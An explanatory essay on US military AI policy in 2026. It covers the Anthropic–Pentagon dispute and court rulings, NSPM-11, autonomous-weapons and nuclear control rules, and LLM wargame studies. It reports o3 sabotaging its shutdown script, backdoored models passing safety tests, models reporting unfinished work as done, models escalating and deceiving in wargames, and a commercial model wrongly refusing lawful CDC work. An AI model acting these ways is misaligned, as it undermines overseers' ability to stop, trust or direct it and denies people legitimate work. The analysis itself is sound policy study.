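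The military operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3 made the talks harder. According to media reports in the court record, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense software company, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Judge Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive who raised the concerns was worried about Claude's competence, the law or something else. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to this use of its technology.

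On February 24, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats do not fit together well, as Judge Lin later pointed out, because the Pentagon would hardly need to keep a company essential to national security out of its systems.

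Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had justified it, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." The military meanwhile kept using Claude, mainly through Palantir's Maven system, and relied on it heavily to pick targets in Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

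### What NSPM-11 requires

Three months later the president issued a policy for all the national security agencies. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), dated June 5 and known as NSPM-11, requires them to adopt only AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." Military testers are familiar with reliability and robustness. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance when conditions change, even beyond those the designers intended.

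Steerability, the less familiar idea, is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives." Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An operator can do this from outside, by watching the system and stopping it, but steering in this sense requires changing how the system works internally.

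That brings steerability close to what alignment researchers study, though steerability is an ability and alignment is a result. The Army could have a perfectly steerable targeting model and still steer it toward camouflage netting by training it on the wrong footage. The definition also doesn't specify who chooses the objectives, and a thief who copied the model could steer it as well as its owner could.

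Other parts of NSPM-11 fill that gap. The memorandum directs the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons so that the AI it adopts respects the chain of command. NSPM-11 defines that chain as the succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective." On a strict reading, command and law cannot conflict, because an officer who gives an unlawful order is no longer acting as part of the chain. In practice, somebody has to notice that the order is unlawful. The memorandum assigns that duty to commanders, directors and agency heads, and does not specify whether an AI should ever refuse an order.

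The directive is blunter about companies. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means," that no "commercial entity or adversary" has the capability to prevent the use of a system that troops depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to modify it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule covers anything a supplier could do, whatever its intentions, and applies equally to friendly suppliers and enemies. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, is slightly looser. It allows a supplier to disable or degrade a system, as well as modify it, with prior approval, which would let an agency ask a supplier to keep an emergency switch.

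As far as the law permits, agencies must terminate contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, including those where the company is only a subcontractor. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year and must report each one to the White House.

Claude Gov would not clearly break the rule. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The words "prevent use of" might cover a contractual limit, since a supplier could threaten to sue or withdraw over a forbidden use. It is less clear whether they cover a refusal that the developer trained into the model before delivery, because the developer no longer has any capability to exercise but the model still refuses the officer's request. To deal with such refusals, an agency would have to rely on the steerability requirement and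 on enough access to the model to retrain it.

NSPM-11 also rescinded NSM-25, the Biden administration's memorandum of October 2024, and its associated guidance. That guidance included a framework that listed forbidden uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, and set minimum safeguards for high-impact uses. The White House said the old policy burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and made the military dependent on single vendors. The new memorandum forbids using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. It left the detailed rules to a policy that officials were to write within 90 days and to a classified annex.

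NSPM-11 also moved responsibility for testing. NSM-25 had made the civilian AI Safety Institute the main contact for developers who volunteered their models for safety tests. NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon (through the director of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence to submit standard testing methods. The president's policy forbids unlawful surveillance, whereas Anthropic's contract forbade mass surveillance of Americans even where the law allowed it.

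### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth's determination relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

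On August 27, Judge Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, holding that the measures were unlawful retaliation for speech. She found that the government's whole rationale was Michael's four-page memo. By then the government had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that Anthropic had forfeited its "trust" through criticism in the press. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

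The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on September 25, 2026, by two votes to one. Judge Katsas's majority opinion takes the Pentagon's reasons largely from the same memo. Michael had objected that the company would not accept every lawful use, that it could change the model's "guardrails" and weights, and that one of its executives had asked a question about the operation abroad. He said the question raised "material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software.

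The judges disagreed over the verb "manipulate" in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that any person may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. The majority used a dictionary definition of "manipulate," "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control," and read "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow," according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court. The majority assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that they made no difference.

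Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the nearby references to sabotage and malicious functions suggested that "manipulate" meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
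|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose acts count | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Final verb in the list of acts | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Free speech | Retaliation for criticism | Exclusion over a contract term, not over speech |
| Notice to Anthropic | The Constitution required it beforehand | Notice afterward was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

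The two rulings can both be right about the meaning of "supply-chain risk", because the California statute is narrower and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of it. Their conclusions about speech and notice are hard to reconcile.

The majority's reading applies to far more companies than Anthropic. A developer that trains a model to decline some requests is skillfully arranging the model's design so that it declines them, and every large AI company whose model ever refuses anything does this. The secretary then mostly decides whether a given refusal is a security risk, since the majority owed the secretary "more deference" on such questions. In its October 13 petition for a rehearing, Anthropic complained of "virtually unchecked power," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic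 Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words supported a different reading. The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

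Anthropic's supporters in the case came from both the security world and the AI industry. The D.C. Circuit listed fifteen groups of outside supporters for Anthropic, including former service secretaries and retired senior officers, former national security officials, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. Leon Panetta, a former secretary of defense, filed jointly with the Institute for Security and Technology. The Pentagon had one outside supporter, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute.

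### The Pentagon's case, step by step

The argument that a supplier's values are a security risk starts from the premise, which hardly anyone disputes, that a model carries its developer's values. Sibarium (2026) reported in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* that in January 2026 Anthropic announced it would train Claude on an 84-page "constitution" meant to instill "good judgment" and "ethical character." A developer that tried to instill no values would still instill some through its choice of training data and of the people who grade the answers.

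Michael adds in his memo that the Pentagon cannot see all of those values from outside and would have to operate a "black box" with possible "hidden biases or backdoors." Anthropic replied that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every Claude model before approving it, and that Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those tests. Judge Lin remarked that the government's record contained no discussion of why testing would be insufficient. Alignment researchers have found that testing can miss problems, since models with planted triggers have passed safety evaluations and some models behave better when they recognize a test. But these findings are a reason to distrust all suppliers equally, so they don't justify excluding Anthropic and buying from its competitors.

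The supplier could also change the model later. According to the memo, Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations." That claim did not hold up in the litigation, because deployed models are static and Anthropic has no access to them. The appeals court made a better argument. Anthropic shapes each new model through training, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," so it must eventually accept whatever the company trains next. That is true, but this danger is slower and more visible than sabotage in mid-battle. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and if the results are bad, it can keep the old one while it looks for another supplier.

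The government's argument also assumes that Anthropic would use such power against operations it dislikes. Eric Hamilton, a lawyer for the administration, told the California court that Anthropic might go beyond "raising concerns and pushing back" and manipulate the software, the Washington Examiner reported. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for any exception to a red line. If that is accurate, it is the most damaging fact in the government's account, because no commander can plan an operation that depends on calling a vendor for permission. The evidence of sabotage is much weaker. Anthropic stated its limits before signing, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company planning to corrupt its product in secret would have had good reason to accept the contract.

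Finally, the government argues that the decision belongs to people voters can hold accountable. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. This is the strongest part of the government's case, and Anthropic conceded much of it when Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions."

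This argument supports buying from another company, which Judge Lin agreed the Pentagon may do. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks. Forbidding contractors to use Claude requires a further argument, and the appeals court accepted an administrative one, that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of inquiring into every use of Claude by every prime contractor.

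### The case for the limits

Anthropic gave two kinds of reasons for its limits, one about what Claude can do and one about what the law covers. On capability, neither side in the California case disputed that models like Claude can be misaligned, or that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. In a January email, Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed guardrails came from knowing "how these particular models behave," including their edge cases and failure modes, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

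The opening of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* says that Anthropic considers Claude not ready for these uses, while the Pentagon insists that it must be the one to decide what its AI tools can safely do. A weapons maker can likewise warn that it has not tested a missile in the cold, and nobody calls that a veto. The Pentagon replies that a manufacturer may report such a limit, but the customer decides whether to accept the risk.

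The Pentagon could add that a limit based on reliability should come with a test for lifting it. If Claude someday outperformed trained soldiers at telling combatants from civilians, the objection to autonomous warfare would be much weaker. Anthropic gave the courts no such threshold in the history that Judge Lin recounts. It also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values," an objection that better test scores would not resolve. The Pentagon therefore had some grounds for suspecting that Anthropic's concerns went beyond reliability.

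The engineering argument is weaker for surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might malfunction and collect more about Americans than its user intended, but it worried more about a system that works as intended. Legislators wrote surveillance law when nobody had enough analysts to read everything, and that shortage protected people whom the statutes did not. A model that can read everything removes that protection without breaking any law.

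The Pentagon responds that Congress is responsible for closing gaps in the law. That is hard to dispute as a matter of democratic principle, but it doesn't follow that a company must sell its product for uses the law doesn't yet address. Suppliers had been free to decline until the 2026 determination. Judge Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If she is right, developers will be able to keep only the limits the Pentagon doesn't object to.

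### A lawful order refused

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts because it applied a limit designed for the public. The government cited the episode repeatedly in court. The refusals were mistakes by any of the three standards, because the agency had authority, the work was legitimate, and the developer, Anthropic, did not want them, since it worked with the agency to fix the problem.

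Even rare mistakes of this kind matter in the field. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 1 percent of lawful requests, and a mission needs 50 requests in a row. If the refusals are independent, the chance of getting through without one is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61 percent, so roughly two missions in five would hit at least one refusal. A commander can plan around refusals that the supplier disclosed in advance, but an unexpected one midway through a mission may get people killed. The Pentagon's worry about values it cannot see is reasonable in this case.

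The harder case is an order that is lawful but that the developer meant to rule out. Suppose the law allows an agency to buy location data collected by phone apps, and an officer orders a model to combine it into a record of where millions of Americans spend their days. A model aligned to command complies, while one trained to keep Anthropic's limit refuses. If the limit exists only in a contract, as it did for Claude Gov, the contract does not stop the model from complying, and the company may never find out. It is unclear what a model that follows "law and ethics" should do, because the law permits something many people would consider wrong. Someone would have to decide in advance which takes priority.

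A contractual limit and a trained refusal pose different risks. Under a contractual limit, the commander can still use the tool, and lawyers can argue later about whether the use was legal. A trained refusal protects the people in the data even if nobody outside the agency ever learns of the order, but it takes the decision away from the officer on the spot. In its briefs and speeches, the Pentagon tended to treat contractual limits as though they were trained refusals.

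### An unlawful order obeyed

American military law requires soldiers to obey lawful orders, and a soldier who carries out a patently illegal one, such as an order to shoot prisoners, can be prosecuted. A model cannot be prosecuted, and one that is steerable in NSPM-11's sense and nothing more will help plan the killing of prisoners as readily as their transport.

The result would be a failure under NSPM-11, which requires systems to comply with applicable law. NSPM-11 relies on commanders to prevent such failures, but this safeguard works only if the commander isn't the one giving the order. In a human army, a leader who wants to commit a large crime needs the cooperation of many subordinates, any of whom may refuse or expose the plan. If models do the subordinates' work, the leader needs fewer people to cooperate. Anthropic's two limits would help only if the crime involved mass surveillance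 or autonomous killing.

Defense officials reasonably reply that models are badly placed to judge legality. A strike's legality may depend on who was in a building an hour ago, and a wiretap's on a warrant in a classified file. A model that demanded proof of legality before each step would have the veto that Hegseth objected to, and an enemy could exploit this by feeding the model false signs that civilians were present.

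Both concerns leave room for an option between obeying and refusing. A model could decline the few orders that no further fact would make lawful, such as an order to kill prisoners. When an order may be unlawful, the model could state its concern, record the order where the person who gave it cannot delete the record, and wait for a second officer to confirm. This would use controllability to protect the chain of command from one of its own members, a purpose NSPM-11 neither mentions nor excludes. Waiting for confirmation would also slow operations, and the Pentagon would have to specify which orders justify the delay.

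### Deceiving an enemy but not a commander

The law of war permits ruses such as decoys and false radio traffic, but it forbids, for example, pretending to surrender in order to attack. Suppose an AI agent runs a deception operation, sending radio messages that suggest a brigade is moving north when it is moving south. The agent must lie to the enemy, tell its commander the truth, and say nothing about the operation to friendly officers who lack the clearance.

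Command and law both allow this, and a developer that permits offensive cyber operations would probably have little reason to object. Although everyone agrees about what the model should do, this may be the hardest of the three cases to train for. Developers usually teach a model to be honest with whoever is talking to it, but here its honesty has to depend on who that person is and what they are authorized to know. The model has to judge both from text that an enemy may have forged.

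If the agent handles 10,000 exchanges a day and correctly judges the other party's authority 99 percent of the time, it makes 100 errors a day. In some, it tells a secret to someone who should not have it. In others, it gives a false or incomplete answer to someone entitled to the truth. Making the agent more guarded reduces leaks but means it deceives its own side more often. To reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, the agent has to get better at recognizing who is authorized, for instance by checking cryptographic credentials that an enemy cannot fake.

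A model designed to conceal information is also harder to test, because evaluators look for concealment. An evasive answer about the brigade is correct when the evaluator lacks the right clearance, but the same answer to the commander is the kind of scheming that Apollo Research wants the military to test for. Evaluators would therefore have to play the enemy, the commander and the uncleared colleague in turn, and check that only the commander gets the full truth, even when the operation has failed. The commander could not assume that the model would report a failure, because models already sometimes report work as finished when they have not done it.

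Intelligence services have a version of this problem with human officers, who lie abroad but must report truthfully at home. They handle it partly by having other people with separate access check the reports. A military model's developer knows the model best but is poorly placed to do this checking. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, and the Pentagon is unlikely to want a company reading its deception plans. Cleared officials who take no part in the operation would have to check the model's reports, using records that the model cannot edit.

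## Human control over weapons and nuclear decisions

People who argue about "human control" of military AI often mean different things by it. Defense officials usually mean that a person controls the use of force, either by judging each attack or by setting the limits within which a machine may attack. Alignment researchers usually mean control over the AI system itself, which requires being able to observe what it is doing, correct it and stop it. NSPM-11 uses "controllability" in the researchers' sense.

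People can control a use of force without controlling the weapon. Dean Korsak, an officer who pressed his superiors to investigate a deadly US airstrike in Syria in 2019, gave Task & Purpose the example of a landmine. It cannot distinguish between friend and foe, and soldiers can hardly recall it once they have laid it, but somebody decided where to put it and why. The same can be true of an attack drone. Suppose a commander approves strikes on any military radar in a certain valley for the next two hours, and the enemy then jams the drone's radio. The commander has chosen the type of target, the place and the time, but cannot call the drone back if refugees enter the valley.

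In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down an American F-18 that nobody had decided to fire at. The crew still had control over the system, because they could have taken the launchers out of automatic mode at any moment.

Military rules have concentrated on the use of force, partly because engineers could assume the off switch would work. That assumption is harder to make with current AI. In 7 of 100 runs of a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script meant to shut it down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The setting was artificial and o3 is now an old model, but no Patriot missile system ever sabotaged its own shutdown.

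### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

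Under the directive, a service that wants an autonomous weapon generally needs approval from senior officials twice, before development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles while an operator watches and can intervene. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, although journalists often describe it that way.

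The 2012 directive was mostly about accidents. As the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, it defined an "unintended engagement" as a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. Its list of possible causes included jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Like the definition of misalignment, this definition depends on what people intended, and it would cover a targeting model that had learned to look for camouflage netting. The safeguards came a few months after an advisory board had urged the Pentagon to use autonomy "more aggressively".

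The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented it, told reporters the revision was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The revision took account of advances in AI, created a senior oversight group and clarified which office does what. It also added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, including the requirement that people be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. The directive therefore covers both kinds of control, though it goes into far more detail about the use of force.

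The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) covers lethal and non-lethal force, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically, but not mines or cyber tools. A military AI agent that broke into foreign networks, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, would therefore not need the senior review that the directive requires.

The January 2023 text of the directive was the most recent version when the Congressional Research Service (2026) described the policy to Congress in March 2026. In June, NSPM-11 gave the secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

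Analysts disagree about how much needs to change. Just Security favors tighter definitions, because people use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and the newer "agentic warfare" interchangeably. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and would treat the whole AI-enabled "kill chain" as a weapon system, including the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. The argument for this is that a drone that only flies to coordinates is not autonomous under the current definition, even if software picked the coordinates and an officer approved them in three seconds. The change would create a great deal of paperwork, because a modern headquarters runs many programs that contribute in some way to a strike.

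Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganizing around these weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### "Appropriate" judgment and "meaningful" control

The United States explained the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks. It called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and even between functions of the same weapon. Under this standard, people had to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they did not have to control it manually.

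Campaigners for a treaty prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 began promoting in 2013. It has no agreed definition either, but most versions set a stricter standard. Horowitz and Paul Scharre tried to define it in a 2015 primer for CNAS, years before Horowitz presented the revised directive. Their definition requires that people make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether the attack is lawful, and that the weapon's design and their training let them control it effectively.

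The two standards can lead to different conclusions about the drone in the valley. A commander who chose the area, the hours and the type of target, and who followed the rules of engagement, has probably exercised appropriate judgment. To decide whether the commander also had meaningful human control, we would ask whether they knew what else in the valley gives off radar signals, and whether that knowledge would stay accurate for two hours. Stricter versions of this standard would also require a way for the commander to intervene after launch.

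Critics can object that "appropriate" lets the people using a weapon decide what is appropriate. But defense writers fairly reply that a strict standard of meaningful control would rule out weapons that hardly anyone objects to. For example, a ship's crew has seconds to respond to a missile attack, and a homing torpedo gets no further instructions once its wire is cut.

Both phrases presuppose that a machine will stay within the limits people give it, so neither has much to do with controlling the AI system itself. They differ on how tight those limits should be and how much people must know when they set them. An alignment researcher would ask how anyone knows that the machine has learned the limits correctly, or that it will stay within them when breaking them would improve its results.

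### When machines outpace commanders

The main worry in the defense literature is speed. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre warned of a "flash war", a term he adapted from the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. Automated trading that day helped drive the Dow Jones index down by nearly 1,000 points in minutes, before the index recovered most of the loss. No trader had wanted a crash, but the programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow.

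In a flash war, two rivals' autonomous systems would react to each other as trading algorithms did in the flash crash. One side's drone might make a move that the other side's software classifies as hostile and responds to, and the first side's software would then respond in turn. If the machines make a move every two seconds and an officer needs two minutes to understand what is happening, they will have made 60 moves before anyone can give an order. Testing offers little protection because neither side will give the other its software to test against. Stock exchanges responded to the flash crash with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices swing too far, but Scharre pointed out that nobody has the authority to call a halt in a war.

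The flash-war analogy fits some kinds of fighting better than others. Software can attack a network in milliseconds, and swarms of drones may soon fight in seconds. Ships and aircraft take hours to get into position, which gives people time to confer. A flash war at sea would require opposing forces already in contact and machines with permission to fire, which governments can refuse to give.

Military officials want speed from AI for different reasons. A Pentagon official told reporters that the point of battlefield AI was to find targets more quickly and so speed up strikes, according to Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). Officials at Special Operations Command described it as a way to give troops more time. The same program could do both, since a commander whose software finds a target in one minute instead of ten can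 use the nine minutes saved to strike sooner or to check the target.

Human review works only if the reviewer is prepared to disagree with the machine. Automation bias, the Patriot crews' habit of trusting the machine, can make that review almost worthless. If a system produces 10,000 target reports and 1 percent are wrong, a reviewer who catches 90 percent of the errors lets 10 through. A tired reviewer who catches 20 percent lets 80 through, although both satisfy a rule that a person must review each report. If engineers cut the error rate to 0.1 percent and the reviewer stops looking for errors because they are so rare, all 10 errors get through, as many as with the careful reviewer and the less accurate system.

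In a study published in 2024, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured how much people rely on AI advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and let them change their answers after seeing advice from either a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew more. If soldiers are similar, a short introductory course could leave them in the group most prone to relying on AI too much.

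War-college writers have mostly treated trust as something for the military profession to earn and manage. *Trusting AI* (2023), a monograph by Anthony Pfaff and colleagues at the Army War College, argued that the Army must add knowledge of data and algorithms to its professional expertise, because commanders who lack it cannot tell when to trust a system. Paul Lushenko, also of the Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval war colleges and found that their trust in AI depended on how the military would use it and who would oversee it. This is encouraging, but officers who say in a survey that human oversight matters may still approve a system's recommendation without checking it when they are tired.

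More human judgment does not always help, either. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but sailors under stress reported that it was descending toward them, and the captain gave the order to fire.

### Nuclear weapons

Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of a person who prevented a nuclear war by doubting a machine. He was the officer on duty on September 26, 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. He reasoned that a real American attack would be much larger, because a small one would provoke retaliation while doing little damage to the Soviet arsenal, so he did not report an attack. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says it is unclear whether an AI would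 have reached the same conclusion, given a doctrine that called for immediate retaliation.

Some invented numbers can illustrate Petrov's reasoning. Suppose the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and the system gives a false alarm once every ten years. When the alarm sounds, the odds are then about 100 to 1 that it is false. Suppose also that half of all false alarms show only a few missiles, but just 1 percent of real attacks would. False alarms are then 50 times as likely as real attacks to show only a few missiles, so if the alarm shows five, the odds that it is false rise to 5,000 to 1. A machine could do this arithmetic more reliably than a frightened officer, but it would go wrong if its designers had not considered what a real attack looks like.

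The United States has long promised that people will make the decision, but its promises differ in how much they cover. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. The framework that accompanied NSM-25 in October 2024 banned AI uses that would remove that human.

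On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. It was the first time the two countries had said so together. The statement was one sentence in a meeting summary and included no definition of control and no way to verify it.

The next month, Congress put a statement of policy into the annual defense authorization act. Under that policy, the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions." This principle covers the execution of an order but not the information on which the president bases it.

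| Commitment | Information that reaches the president | The decision or its execution | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Covered | Covered | Policy of the Biden administration |
| Framework under NSM-25, October 2024 | Covered | Covered | Rescinded with NSM-25 in June 2026 |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Not mentioned | Decision covered | Political statement |
| Defense authorization act, December 2024 | Not mentioned | Execution covered | Statement of policy in law |

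NSPM-11's classified annex may well restate the ban that accompanied NSM-25. If it does not, the strongest remaining text does not cover the stage where AI is most likely to be used. Nobody in Washington proposes to let a model launch missiles, but many people want AI to analyze satellite images and detect launches. A president who has to decide before incoming missiles land may have about ten minutes. If an AI system reports a 97 percent chance of an attack, the president still makes the decision but can hardly be expected to judge in that time whether the figure is reliable.

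According to Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, the Pentagon's position is that AI will never dominate the human "decision loop". Some AI scientists think the Pentagon is already sliding toward that outcome because it is rushing the latest models into its defenses around the world.

### Language models in wargames

Several research teams have had language models play national leaders in a crisis. The first well-known study was *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. In each simulation, one model played all eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions ranging from diplomatic visits to a full nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three starting scenarios: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

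All five models escalated, often in sudden, hard-to-predict jumps. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the extra training that makes a chatbot helpful and harmless. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, one of the researchers, later said that the models seemed to understand escalation but not de-escalation.

The study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. The same year, Max Lamparth, Schneider and others ran a fictional US-China crisis with 214 national security experts and compared their choices with those of simulated teams of language models. The models made many of the same choices as the experts but differed markedly on others. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the players' choices.

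Those models are now several generations old. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns in total.

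In 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give way or withdraw, however badly it was losing, and threats provoked counter-threats more often than compliance. The models also deceived each other without being instructed to. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive when the game had a deadline.

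The results are better evidence about tendencies, such as the refusal to back down, than about the probability of a war. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, so a 17 percent chance of nuclear use on each turn, independent of the other turns, would be enough to produce the 95 percent figure that made the headlines. The models presumably also recognized that they were playing a game. Human players have sometimes used nuclear weapons in games too, and Payne had no human players for comparison.

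A common objection to all these studies is that people, not AI, would start a nuclear war. People would indeed give the order. No government lets a chatbot make that decision, and Payne himself doubted that anyone would give a machine control of nuclear missiles. But an adviser can cause a war without giving orders, and staff officers already use language models to summarize intelligence and draft options. If the draft contains six ways to escalate and none to back down, the general who picks one has still kept control over the use of force in the sense of Directive 3000.09.

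### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a report that an analyst had produced with AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to the analyst's report, the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military planes were in the air, according to passages from CNN's story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials looked into the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war."

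An analyst at Special Operations Command gave intelligence about the Chinese ship's manifest to a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI to write up the conclusion as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product, so readers had no reason to suspect that a chatbot was behind it.

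CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not say where the ship was bound. Many outlets carried the story, but all relied on CNN and its four anonymous sources, so their reports do not independently confirm it. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

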